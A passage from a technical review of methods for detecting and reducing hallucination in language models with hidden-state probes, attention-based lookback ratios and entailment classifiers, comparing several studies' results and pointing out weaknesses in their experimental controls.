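Azaria and Mitchell tried layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 of two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2-7B, leaving out the first half of each network. CH-Wang and colleagues trained separate probes on a token's vector at two points in every layer, after attention and after the feed-forward network. Their probes reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4. Performance generally improved until somewhere between layers 10 and 20 and then usually declined, although on news summaries it improved again between layers 30 and 40.

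CH-Wang and colleagues also combined the outputs of all these probes in an ensemble, using logistic regression. Its F1 was only one or two points higher than that of the best single layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. Different layers therefore seem to contain much the same information about hallucination.

Even if many layers work, nobody knows in advance which is best. Lee and colleagues found that the best layer was 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Mistral-7B and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also locates the signal in the middle layers, for models stored at reduced numerical precision. But picking the layer with the highest test score requires test data, which a deployed guide doesn't have.

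Lee and colleagues measured the resulting loss in performance. Their method, LayerMix, uses only training data. It scores a probe at every layer by five-fold cross-validation, then averages the probabilities from the five best layers. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Layers used | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 89.5% | 93.6% | 91.7% | 91.8% |
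| Middle | 92.4% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| Average of all | 91.6% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| Average of five (LayerMix) | 94.2% | 96.2% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Best single layer in hindsight | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 95.2% |

The last layer is the worst choice here. The middle layer needs no tuning at all and comes within 1.3 points of LayerMix.

In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at each layer and averaged the totals that go into σ, giving every layer equal weight. Their probes used the output of one attention head per layer, but full hidden states worked about as well on two datasets and better on a third. Across six models and three sets of true and false statements, the average over all layers had a mean AUROC of 89.7%, compared with 87.5% for the single layer that did best on the training data. Averaging scored higher in all 18 combinations of model and dataset,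 by between 0.6 and 5.2 points.

Their results also show how arbitrary the choice of a single layer can be. They split each dataset into five parts and chose a layer five times, leaving out a different part each time. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, the five choices were all different.

Learning a weight for each layer did not help, and the average AUROC was 89.6%. The layers' scores overlap so much that there is little to gain. The weights are also hard to estimate, because the method requires estimating how every pair of layers varies together, which for 32 layers means 528 quantities. When Guo and colleagues cut the training data for the weights to a sixteenth, the standard method of learning them did worse than equal weighting in every case, by up to 9.2 points.

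The two papers differ on whether to drop weak layers. In Lee and colleagues' tests, averaging all layers scored 2.6 points lower than LayerMix on TruthfulQA, but no lower on FaithDial. Relying on a single layer tuned on the training data is risky when future data are unknown. An equal-weight average over several layers is safer, and the middle layer is a reasonable default when tuning isn't practical.

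However, these experiments drew training and test examples from the same datasets. They show that averaging reduces the harm from a noisy choice of layer, which is a smaller problem than distribution shift. If the probes at every layer have learned the same quirk of the training data, averaging them won't remove it. A fair test under shift has to fix the layer beforehand. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) does this by choosing the best layer on the original statements and keeping it for altered versions.

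### Telling candidates apart

All candidates for the next token share the current hidden state, so a probe on that state would add the same amount to each candidate's score and leave their order unchanged. In beam search, the probe could favour one partial text over another, but it could not guide the choice of next token in either.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) therefore distinguishes probing before the model has generated an answer from probing after it has processed one. In a further test, on TruthfulQA, HalluTracer probed the model before it answered and predicted whether the answer would contain an error, with an AUROC of 71% to 81% depending on the model. This prediction could help decide when to retrieve a source or use guided decoding. It can't help choose among several answers to the same question, because they would all get the same score.

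For multiple-choice questions, *LUMOS* (2026) appends each of the four options to the question, runs the model on each version, and picks the option whose final-token hidden state gets the highest truthfulness score from the probe. Scoring single tokens this way takes a lot of computation, because a beam search with five partial texts and twelve candidates for each would have to process 60 tokens at every step to keep five.

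Even then, the probe might act too soon. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the sign of an error may appear only later, as the model processes what it has just written. Scoring chunks avoids the extra computation and lets a chunk's later tokens reveal an error in its earlier ones. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest using their probes to filter candidates in beam search, or to discard a faulty passage and sample again, but they did not test either.

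Another solution is to give the probe both the shared hidden state and the candidate token's embedding, the fixed vector that represents the token when it enters the model. The probe can then score every candidate without running the model on any of them.

### A probe that scores each token

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a decoder on this two-input design. Unusually, they did not train the probe on hallucination labels. They trained it to predict how much a candidate's probability depends on a block of layers that seems to supply facts:

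δ = log p(candidate) − log p(candidate with the block switched off)

To find the block, they gave each model trivia questions that it could answer, switched off the feed-forward networks in seven neighbouring layers at a time, and looked for the largest drop in the probability of the right answer. Of the five overlapping blocks they tried, layers 12 to 18 mattered most in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B. This method chooses layers by their effect on the model's answers rather than by a probe's score.

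Names, numbers and answers had high values of δ, while words such as "the" had values near zero. Hallucinated tokens had extreme values more often than other tokens did. The decoder therefore adds 0.3 to a candidate's log-probability if δ is between 0.5 and 3, and subtracts 0.5 × (δ − 3) if δ is higher. If one candidate has a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 5, and another has a probability of 0.3 and a δ of 2, their scores are −1.69 and −0.90, so the less probable token ranks higher.

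Measuring δ directly requires running the model twice, with and without the block. The probe, a small neural network, instead estimates δ from the hidden state at the block's last layer and the candidate's embedding. In one example, Llama was asked which Northern European country had done best in the PISA school tests since 2015. It answered Finland without guidance and Estonia, the correct answer, with guidance.

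All the tests were closed-book. The table gives the share of TruthfulQA answers that a judge model rated truthful, the share it rated informative, and the product of the two shares. It also gives the share of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supported.

| Model and decoder | Truthful | Informative | Product | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, greedy | 62.9% | 69.9% | 44.4% | 47.1% |
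| Llama, beam search | 63.6% | 71.3% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| Llama, guided | 62.0% | 78.2% | 48.5% | 67.2% |
| Mistral, greedy | 66.3% | 62.3% | 41.6% | 47.0% |
| Mistral, beam search | 66.9% | 63.2% | 42.6% | 48.2% |
| Mistral, guided | 67.6% | 65.3% | 43.4% | 47.9% |
| Qwen, greedy | 65.0% | 60.9% | 39.7% | 40.7% |
| Qwen, beam search | 65.5% | 62.7% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Qwen, guided | 66.4% | 62.8% | 42.2% | 40.8% |

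The only large gain in factual accuracy was on Llama's biographies. Llama's TruthfulQA answers became more informative and slightly less truthful. The other differences from ordinary beam search were a point or two and may be noise. In a pilot with 100 questions, two runs of the same guided decoder had products of 52.8% and 48.2%.

On short factual questions from Natural Questions, the share of Llama's answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 10.1% to 1.8% with guided decoding. Much of this drop comes from the format, since the guided answers were almost four times as long. When Ryu and colleagues counted any answer that contained the right phrase, guided decoding scored 75.8%, about the same as greedy decoding (75.4%) and a little below beam search (77.3%).

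Replacing the probe with the exact δ gave slightly lower products on TruthfulQA for all three models and took about twice as long, so the probe does not seem to be the weak point. With the probe, guided decoding of Llama took 27.5 milliseconds per token, compared with 25.0 for greedy decoding and 38.5 for ordinary beam search. It was faster than beam search because a rule stops the search early.

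### A chunk-level guide for image captions

Results are stronger for models that describe images, where the source is the image and a typical hallucination is an object that isn't in it. The guide in *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internals but not its hidden states. For each object word, its inputs are each head's attention to the image, the model's confidence in its chosen token, the word's position in the caption, and how often the caption has mentioned the object.

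Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come late. On average, attention is therefore higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones, but at most positions it is as high or higher for the hallucinated ones. A classifier trained on the raw averages could label objects as hallucinated just because they come late.

Zohrabi and colleagues separate the two effects. One classifier learns from data rebalanced so that position and repetition alone predict nothing, and outputs a probability f that the object is real. A second uses only position and repetition, and outputs a probability g. The combined probability is

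f × g / (f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g))

When f is 0.6, an early object with a g of 0.9 ends up at 93%, while a late object with a g of 0.5 stays at 60%.

The decoder samples five continuations of up to 20 tokens, keeps the one with the lowest score, and repeats. Leaving out small terms that mainly break ties, the score is

hallucinated objects − β × correct objects

The weight β gives credit for correct objects, since a caption can avoid all hallucination by mentioning nothing. Suppose one continuation has six correct objects and one hallucinated, and another has two correct and none hallucinated. At β = 0.1 the scores are 0.4 and −0.2, and since lower is better, the second continuation wins. At β = 0.3 they are −0.8 and −0.6, so the first wins despite its error. Zohrabi and colleagues used 0.1, at which one hallucinated object cancels out ten correct ones, and report no results for other values.

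They compared guided decoding with ordinary beam search on 500 images. In the table, F1 combines the share of mentioned objects that are in the image with coverage, which is the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions. The last column shows coverage estimated from the previous two columns.

| Model | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of objects | F1 | Coverage (estimate) |
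|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.0% → 25.2% | 15.6% → 7.2% | 74.6 → 76.1 | 67% → 64% |
| Shikra | 44.2% → 19.6% | 13.6% → 5.8% | 74.5 → 74.4 | 65% → 61% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.6% → 10.3% | 10.5% → 4.1% | 69.2 → 69.7 | 56% → 55% |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.8% → 15.6% | 7.9% → 4.9% | 74.9 → 75.2 | 63% → 62% |
| InternVL3.5 | 34.6% → 15.0% | 9.5% → 5.2% | 73.7 → 74.0 | 62% → 61% |

The guide cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object by 40% to 67%, and the two newest models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, also benefited. Coverage seems to have fallen by one to four points, although F1 scores stayed nearly constant. The same program, CHAIR, labelled the training data and graded the final captions, so some of the improvement may come from the guide learning the quirks of CHAIR's labelling.

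The internal signals also helped the decoder less than the detection results would suggest. Removing the attention features lowered the classifier's AUROC on LLaVA-1.5 from 93.5% to 82.8%. In guided decoding, removing the detailed attention features raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object only from 25.2% to 26.4%, or six more captions in 500.

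## The direct comparison of 2024: one decoder, three kinds of classifier

Chuang and colleagues tested entailment classifiers, hidden-state probes and their own attention-based classifier in the same decoder, changing only the classifier between runs. All runs used LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023. Their attention-based classifier and a large entailment model worked about equally well, and the hidden-state probes did much worse. This ranking supports only limited conclusions because the classifiers had very different amounts of training data and the experiment lacked an important control.

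### The lookback ratio

Chuang and colleagues suspected that contextual hallucination depends on how much attention the model gives to the source compared with its own recent output. For each attention head at each step, they compute A(source), the average attention weight on a source token, and A(output), the average weight on a token generated so far. Then

lookback ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(output))

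Suppose the source is a 500-token article, the model has written 50 tokens of summary, and one head puts 80% of its attention on the article and 20% on the summary. The average attention per token is 0.80/500 = 0.0016 for the article and 0.20/50 = 0.0040 for the summary, so the ratio is 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.0040), or 0.29. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens has a ratio of 0.5.

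Because the formula uses averages, the ratio also changes with the lengths of the article and the summary. If the same head splits its attention 80 to 20 after 100 tokens of summary, its ratio rises to 0.44. With a 1,000-token article and 50 tokens of summary, the same split gives 0.17. A classifier trained on these ratios could therefore learn partly from a chunk's position in the output. Zohrabi and colleagues later separated position from attention in image captions for a similar reason, but Chuang and colleagues' classifier does not correct for position.

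Each token yields one ratio per head, or 1,024 in all. A logistic regression takes the average of each ratio over a chunk and outputs the probability that the chunk is faithful. A simple hidden-state probe works the same way but needs four times as many weights.

In the learned weights, a high ratio, meaning relatively more attention to the source, went with faithful text for some heads and with hallucination for others. A classifier trained on answers and tested on summaries had an AUROC of 85.3% with all heads and 82.8% with the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign. With only the 100 most positive heads it reached 75.4%, and with only the 100 most negative, 74.4%. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the negative heads keep the output consistent with itself and so need to attend to that output. The middle layers were the most useful. Using only layers 13 to 16 gave 81.2%,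 and using only layers 17 to 20 gave 80.8%, while no other block of four layers exceeded 76%.

### Training data and labels

Using greedy decoding, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarized 1,000 CNN/DM articles and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Each question came with a document containing the answer, placed between two irrelevant ones. GPT-4o then judged every output and listed any unsupported phrases. It labeled 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers free of hallucination.

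Chuang and colleagues had considered using HaluEval, a dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote the hallucinated examples and people wrote the correct ones. They worried that a classifier would learn to tell GPT-3.5's text from human text. They also expected a model's attention weights to be more informative when that model had written the text.

Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers. They saw each verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement somewhat.

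The study divides outputs into training examples in two ways. With marked spans, each phrase that GPT-4o listed is a hallucinated example. The faithful examples are the text before the first such phrase, the text after the last one, and outputs with no such phrase. With windows, every run of eight consecutive tokens is an example, and it counts as hallucinated if it overlaps a listed phrase. A decoder has to work with something like windows, because text that is still being generated has no marked spans.

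Besides the lookback classifier, the comparison includes:

- A large entailment model published by the company Vectara, which builds on DeBERTa-v3-base, a small pretrained transformer. Its training data came to about 731,000 examples.
- A small-data entailment model, which Chuang and colleagues made by fine-tuning DeBERTa-v3-base on their own labelled outputs.
- Hidden-state probes at layers 24, 28 and 32. This choice follows Azaria and Mitchell, whose best results came from layers near 28.

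### Detection on a new task

The table gives AUROC in percent. For "own task", Chuang and colleagues trained on half of the examples from one task and tested on the other half. For "new task", they trained on one task and tested on the other.

| Classifier | Training → new task | Spans, own task | Spans, new task | Windows, own task | Windows, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large entailment | public data → summaries | – | 76.6 | – | 57.1 |
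| Large entailment | public data → answers | – | 58.6 | – | 61.8 |
| Small-data entailment | answers → summaries | – | 55.1 | – | 53.0 |
| Small-data entailment | summaries → answers | – | 71.0 | – | 64.9 |
| Probe, layer 32 | answers → summaries | 89.6 | 79.4 | 97.1 | 56.1 |
| Probe, layer 32 | summaries → answers | 82.5 | 81.8 | 94.8 | 59.4 |
| Probe, layer 28 | answers → summaries | 91.4 | 83.6 | 97.3 | 57.7 |
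| Probe, layer 28 | summaries → answers | 83.3 | 84.7 | 95.2 | 58.8 |
| Probe, layer 24 | answers → summaries | 92.0 | 81.3 | 97.4 | 58.3 |
| Probe, layer 24 | summaries → answers | 83.1 | 83.0 | 97.4 | 58.3 |
| Lookback | answers → summaries | 91.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| Lookback | summaries → answers | 88.8 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 66.0 |

On marked spans, the probes and the lookback classifier did about equally well on a new task. On windows, every classifier did badly, but the lookback classifier had 66% and the probes 56% to 59%. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the probes overfit their own task and that lookback ratios generalize better. (The two layer-24 rows have identical window scores, even on the training data, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

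Using hidden states from more layers did not improve the probes. Joining the hidden states of layers 20, 24, 28 and 32 into one vector of 16,384 numbers gave 58.8% on summaries and 59.2% on answers. Averaging all 32 layers gave 57.3% and 59.2%. Probes on the output of the attention blocks, which some researchers had recommended, scored between 56.3% and 60.7%.

The probes may still have been weaker than they needed to be. Chuang and colleagues tried no single layer below 20, while Lee and colleagues later found the best layer between 14 and 18 in models of about this size. The logistic regressions used the same default penalty on large weights, which can restrain them unequally. Lookback ratios lie between 0 and 1, so a classifier needs fairly large weights to use small differences between them. Hidden-state values have no such limit, and where they vary more widely, the same penalty restrains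 a probe less.

The probes' window scores on their own task look too high. Windows should be harder to classify than marked spans, because a window can mix supported and unsupported words. Yet the layer-28 probe trained on answers scored 91.4% on spans and 97.3% on windows.

Overlap between the training and test halves could explain this. A 150-token output contains 143 eight-token windows, each sharing seven tokens with the next. If Chuang and colleagues assigned windows to the two halves at random, about three-quarters of test windows would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training half, usually with the same label. A probe could then score well by recognizing near-copies. They don't state whether they divided the windows or the whole outputs, and the instructions published with their code don't make this clear.

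One of their other experiments suggests that overlap inflated the scores. For the 13B version of the model, they trained a lookback classifier on about 2,500 answers to one set of questions and tested it on answers to a separate set. Its AUROC on marked spans was 93.3%, slightly better than the 7B classifier's own-task score. On windows it was 63.7%, compared with 87.1% for the 7B classifier. The change of model may explain some of that gap, since the 13B classifier also scored five or six points lower on windows from a new task. The remaining gap is more than 15 points, most likely because the halves shared text.

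If so, the scores fell from 97% to 58% mostly because the 97% was inflated, and the probes may never have been good at judging unseen eight-token windows, even from their own task. The two tasks share no outputs, so the new-task scores don't have this problem, and the lookback classifier's lead of about eight points on the new task is evidence in its favor.

### Guiding the decoder

In the decoding test, the guiding classifier selected among eight continuations of eight tokens each, sampled at temperature 0.9 with a nucleus threshold of 0.95. The lookback classifier and the probes were trained on windows of CNN/DM summaries.

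Chuang and colleagues used three test sets. XSum is a new dataset for the same task, with 1,000 articles, and its score is the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o judged fully supported. For Natural Questions, the score is the percentage of answers that contain a reference answer. MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations. For 50 questions, GPT-4o rated the second reply from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the conversation so far, which serves as the source. The last column gives GPT-4's ratings of overall quality on the original benchmark.

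| Guide | XSum | Natural Questions | MT-Bench, faithfulness | MT-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 49.0 | 71.2 | 6.08 | 5.10 |
| Large entailment | 59.0 | 74.2 | 6.12 | 5.03 |
| Small-data entailment | 44.1 | 72.5 | 5.72 | 4.99 |
| Probe, layer 32 | 48.3 | 73.9 | 5.49 | 4.91 |
| Probe, layer 28 | 48.9 | 73.0 | 5.71 | 5.06 |
| Probe, layer 24 | 47.5 | 73.9 | 5.65 | 5.16 |
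| Lookback | 58.6 | 74.2 | 6.27 | 5.10 |

Each score comes from a single run. With 1,000 articles, the standard error is about 1.6 points for each XSum score and about 2.2 points for the difference between two scores. The lookback classifier's gains of nearly 10 points over greedy decoding and over the best probe are therefore far too large to be chance, while its 0.4-point deficit against the large entailment model could easily be chance. On Natural Questions, the standard error of a difference is about 1.2 points, so the best guides are distinguishable from greedy decoding but not from the probes.

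The MT-Bench differences are weak evidence. If ratings of single replies had a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 50 replies would have a standard error of about 0.3, which is larger than the lookback classifier's 0.19-point lead over greedy decoding.

GPT-4o both labelled the training data and graded the XSum summaries, so the guides trained on its labels could have learned its quirks. This can't explain the large entailment model's score, since that model wasn't trained on GPT-4o labels from this study. The grading prompt also included XSum's reference summary, which often contains details missing from the article. GPT-4o had instructions to rely only on the article, but it may have been more lenient about such details when they also appeared in the reference. Any such leniency would apply to every guide.

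An article about Beyoncé's earnings illustrates how the lookback guide works. With greedy decoding, the model wrote that she had earned an estimated $100 million, a figure that does not appear in the article. With the guide, one set of candidates included chunks giving $100 million and $80 million, which scored 0.05 and 0.12. The decoder chose a chunk crediting endorsement deals and a surprise album, which scored 0.94, so the summary avoided the total. At an earlier step, a chunk that put her earnings at $30 million had scored 0.65. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have passed it, but the decoder rejected it because other candidates scored 0.97 and 0.99.

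Chuang and colleagues repeated the test with chunks of four and sixteen tokens.

| Guide | XSum, 4 | XSum, 8 | XSum, 16 | Questions, 4 | Questions, 8 | Questions, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large entailment | 57.3 | 59.0 | 62.1 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Probe, layer 32 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 72.7 |
| Probe, layer 28 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 47.1 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| Probe, layer 24 | 47.6 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 75.0 | 73.9 | 72.5 |
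| Lookback | 53.2 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 74.3 |

On XSum, the lookback classifier beat every probe by at least 4 points at all three chunk sizes. It tied with the large entailment model at eight tokens and trailed it by about 4 points at the other two sizes. The entailment model improved steadily as chunks got longer, as expected of a classifier trained on whole sentences, and was probably the best guide on XSum. On Natural Questions, the order of the guides changed with chunk size, and most of the differences were small enough to be noise.

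### The missing control

Greedy decoding is a poor baseline for guided decoding, which picks from random samples. The commands published with Chuang and colleagues' code turn on sampling only for the guided runs, so those runs differ from greedy decoding in both sampling and guidance. A better control would pick one of the eight candidates at random, which is equivalent to ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.9. Neither the original paper nor Chuang's doctoral thesis, which includes the study as a chapter, reports such a run. The thesis does use random choice as a control for another decoding method, which compares a model's layers.

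On XSum, comparing the probes with an unguided sampling control could make them look better. Sampling usually lowers faithfulness, although Wan and colleagues found only a small drop on XSum with a different model. If unguided sampling had scored 44% here, a probe that reached 48% would have helped, but not enough to offset the loss from sampling. The small-data entailment model, at 44.1%, would have been no better than a random pick. Without the control, nobody can tell whether these guides were useless, slightly useful or harmful.

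On Natural Questions, the control could make all the guides look worse. Every guide beat greedy decoding at every chunk size, even those that detected hallucinations barely better than chance, so some of the gain may come from sampling. The scoring also counts any answer that contains the right phrase, which gives longer answers more chances to score, and Chuang and colleagues do not report answer lengths.

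The guides can be compared with each other without the control, because all of them were used to choose among candidates sampled in the same way. The lookback classifier's lead over the probes on XSum is therefore still valid.

### Does distribution shift explain the probes' failure?

Chuang and colleagues suggest that the probes failed on XSum "probably due to the issue of distribution shift", but several of their results fit this explanation poorly.

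The probes were trained on news summaries, so distribution shift should have hurt them more on Natural Questions, a different task, than on XSum, which also consists of news summaries. Instead, with eight-token chunks, they beat greedy decoding by 1.8 to 2.7 points on Natural Questions and fell slightly below it on XSum. This is evidence against the distribution-shift explanation, but the missing control weakens that evidence, since sampling alone might have produced the gain on Natural Questions.

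The results on marked spans also count against the explanation. The layer-28 probe trained on summaries scored 83.3% on other summaries and 84.7% on answers, so it did no worse on the new task. But marked spans may be an unusually easy test. The hallucinated ones are mostly short phrases, while the faithful ones can be whole answers. A probe could partly rely on the difference between a few names or numbers and the average of a long passage, and that difference would carry over between tasks.

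A simpler explanation is that the probes learned too little about hallucination in eight-token windows to guide summaries of any kind. Training and test windows probably overlapped, which would have hidden this failure. Testing a layer-28 probe on windows from CNN/DM articles not used to train it would help decide between the two explanations. A score near 95% would support distribution shift, while a score near 60% would mean that the probe was weak even on CNN/DM. Measuring each classifier's AUROC on XSum would also help, but the study doesn't report it.

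The training summaries came from greedy decoding, while the guides scored text sampled at a temperature of 0.9, so some shift certainly occurred. It affected the lookback classifier as much as the probes. The study therefore shows that one set of features worked better than another in this decoder, but not why. Finding out whether hidden-state probes generally transfer badly would require experiments designed to test that.

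### Unequal training data

The large entailment model takes text as input and was trained on roughly 700 times as many examples as the lookback classifier, which uses attention weights. Their near tie with eight-token chunks could mean that attention is a much richer signal, which makes up for the smaller training set. It could also mean that both had reached the limit of what choosing among eight samples can achieve, although the entailment model's 62.1% with longer chunks suggests there was some room left to improve.

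The small-data entailment model was meant to remove the difference in data, and using it lowered the text-based guide's score on XSum from 59.0% to 44.1%. But the two classifiers still differ in how much they have to learn. The lookback classifier fits about a thousand weights to features that already describe how the model uses the source, while fine-tuning DeBERTa-v3-base adjusts a whole network to learn what support by a source looks like from around a thousand summaries. The poor result is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about entailment classifiers as people normally use them.

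The kind of data probably mattered as well as the amount. Chuang and colleagues say that most of the large model's training data came from three public datasets: FEVER and VitaminC, which contain claims to check against evidence, and PAWS, which contains sentence pairs with scrambled word order. PAWS targets the word-overlap shortcut that Falke and colleagues suspected their classifiers of using.

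The experiment did not include a lookback classifier or a probe trained on much more data. Labelling the 1,000 CNN/DM summaries with GPT-4o cost about $12, so 731,000 more labels would have cost roughly $9,000, and a tenth as many would have been enough to show whether the scores were still rising. More data could have helped the probes most, because they have four times as many weights as the lookback classifier and fitted their training data almost perfectly.

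The result still helps in choosing a guide. Given a thousand labelled outputs from the model being guided, lookback ratios were a much better basis for a guide than hidden states, but a public entailment model did at least as well as lookback ratios without any labelled outputs from that model.

### Moving the classifier to a larger model

Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier trained on the 7B model to guide LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. To match the two models' heads, they fitted a regression using both models' attention weights on the same texts, which required no new labels.

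On marked spans, the borrowed classifier's AUROC was 6 to 13 points lower than that of a classifier trained on the 13B model itself. On windows it was at most 1.6 points lower, but even the 13B model's own classifier had an AUROC of only 60% to 64% there. The table gives the decoding results. The missing 13B scores come from Chuang's thesis.

| Guide for the 13B model | Training data | XSum | Natural Questions |
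|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | – | 52.9 | 74.0 |
| Large entailment | public data | 59.6 | 74.4 |
| Lookback, trained on 13B | summaries | 57.9 | 74.8 |
| Lookback, trained on 13B | answers | – | 75.6 |
| Lookback, trained on 7B | summaries | 56.1 | 73.7 |
| Lookback, trained on 7B | answers | – | 76.4 |

The borrowed classifier gained 3.2 points over greedy decoding on XSum, but that is only about 1.5 standard errors and could be chance. On Natural Questions, it scored higher than the 13B model's own classifier when both were trained on answers, which shows how noisy single runs are. The gain disappeared when both the model and the task changed. The large entailment model needed no conversion and had the best XSum score.

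### Later tests of the lookback classifier

In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) tested the lookback classifier on RAGTruth, a dataset of outputs from six models in which annotators marked the hallucinated spans. The table gives F1 scores for labelling individual tokens.

| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
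| Lookback, single tokens | 13.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lookback, eight-token windows | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
| Ogasa and Arase's detector | 55.6 | 55.2 | 44.5 |

The lookback classifier almost never flagged anything. On question answering, the eight-token version found 12.6% of the hallucinated tokens, and 54.3% of its flags were correct. Ogasa and Arase attribute this to the rarity of hallucinated tokens, which led the classifier to predict the majority label nearly every time. They also suspect it performs poorly on long sources; the articles and data tables averaged over 700 tokens, compared with 400 for the question-answering passages.

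These poor scores matter less for guiding generation than for detecting hallucinations, because F1 depends on a fixed threshold, while guided decoding only needs the best candidate to rank first, as in the Beyoncé example. The test also used attention weights from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as it processed text that other models had written, a setting that Chuang and colleagues had deliberately avoided. The lookback ratio's more serious weakness is that it brought no improvement when added to Ogasa and Arase's own features, which measure how much attention each output token receives and how widely attention is spread.

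A related detector did much better on RAGTruth when it used attention from the model that had written the text. *COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of each head's attention that falls on the source. Its features include the average, variability and trend of that share over the last 4, 8 and 16 tokens, and gradient-boosted decision trees replace the logistic regression. The AUROC on RAGTruth was between 79% and 91% for four models, and for Qwen2.5-7B it reached 95% on XSum. Sahay and colleagues split their data by example, so pieces of one output could not land in both the training and the test set. They report no test on a dataset that the detector was not trained on, so these results do not show how well it transfers.

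When COMPASS's detector estimates a higher risk of hallucination, the system increases the attention that selected heads give to the source, and the model continues writing a single text. Chuang and colleagues had proposed something similar as a faster alternative to sampling, since their guided decoder took 20 to 30 seconds per example with the 7B model. In *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also edit attention and report fewer hallucinations in summaries and in answers based on a supplied text.

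COMPASS lowered hallucination rates by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points, with the smallest reduction on XSum. These figures can't be compared with the lookback guide's 9.6-point gain, because the models, the judges and the unguided runs all differ. Sahay and colleagues list lookback-guided decoding among their baselines, but their main results table compares COMPASS only with the unmodified models.

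## Entailment classifiers on data unlike their training data

An entailment classifier may learn shortcuts that work only on text similar to its training examples. Many researchers, however, expect a classifier trained on general examples to also work on legal summaries or a new model's output, because entailment can hold between any two texts, whatever their subject or author. The 2024 comparison fits this expectation, because the large entailment model did as well as the lookback classifier without any labelled outputs from LLaMA-2.

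Qiu and colleagues ran a more direct test. They compared a general classifier with a specialized one in the same decoder, called TWEAK, first on data like the specialized classifier's training data and then on other data.

### A general classifier and a specialist in one decoder

In TWEAK, a language model (BART-large or T5-large) turns a list of facts into prose. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, largest city, Dublin). The model has to describe every fact and add nothing. A general entailment classifier learned from prose premises, so a premise made of triples is unlike its training data.

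For each candidate token, TWEAK scores two texts. The backward hypothesis is the text so far, including the candidate. The forward hypothesis comes from lookahead. The general classifier gets the whole completed description as its forward hypothesis, while the specialist gets only the newly added part. The guide's score is

g = w × h(backward) + (1 − w) × h(forward)

Here h is the classifier's support score for a text, and w is the fraction of the completed description already written. If the backward hypothesis scores 0.3 and the forward one 0.8, g is 0.68 after 5 of 20 tokens (w = 0.25) and 0.43 after 15 (w = 0.75). Short fragments, which are the hardest to judge, therefore count least. Qiu and colleagues also ran the general classifier with w fixed at 1 (backward only) and at 0 (forward only).

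The specialist, which they call a hypothesis verification model, was trained on FATE, a dataset they built from 18,102 descriptions in WebNLG, which pairs triples with matching prose. A large language model altered one triple in each example, then changed as few words of the description as possible to match. During training, a program cuts each description in two at a random point. A piece counts as unsupported if it contains any of the changed words, and as supported otherwise.

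For example, suppose the altered description "Dublin is Ireland's national capital" is cut after "Ireland's". The first piece is supported, but the second is not, because the original triple is only about the largest city, even though the sentence is true. The verifier therefore learns to accept a fragment until an error appears in it. This is close to the definition of entailment that Harary and colleagues later proposed for fragments.

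The verifier also checks each triple separately, while the general classifier takes them all as one premise. In one example, five triples described the career of the footballer Aleksandr Chumakov. Ordinary beam search and generation guided by the general classifier both claimed that the club FC Torpedo Moscow was affiliated with the Soviet national team. The triples linked the national team only to Chumakov, and the verifier steered the text away from the words "affiliated with".

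### The reversal on other datasets

Qiu and colleagues then used two more datasets of triples and prose, TekGen and GenWiki. They trained the language models on each dataset but left the verifier unchanged, so its domain was new but its task was the same. For the general classifier, the task was new on all three datasets, and the text came in fragments rather than the full sentences it was trained on.

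The table gives results for T5-large. FactKB is an automatic faithfulness score, and BLEU measures how many word sequences the output shares with a reference description.

| Guide | WebNLG, FactKB | WebNLG, BLEU | TekGen, FactKB | TekGen, BLEU | GenWiki, FactKB | GenWiki, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (beam search) | 31.29 | 58.93 | 11.64 | 21.35 | 14.67 | 37.25 |
| General, backward only | 31.49 | 44.96 | 12.12 | 19.98 | 23.78 | 18.25 |
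| General, forward only | 33.03 | 53.51 | 16.51 | 8.57 | 25.22 | 12.65 |
| General, both | 32.71 | 51.71 | 15.86 | 10.66 | 29.57 | 11.53 |
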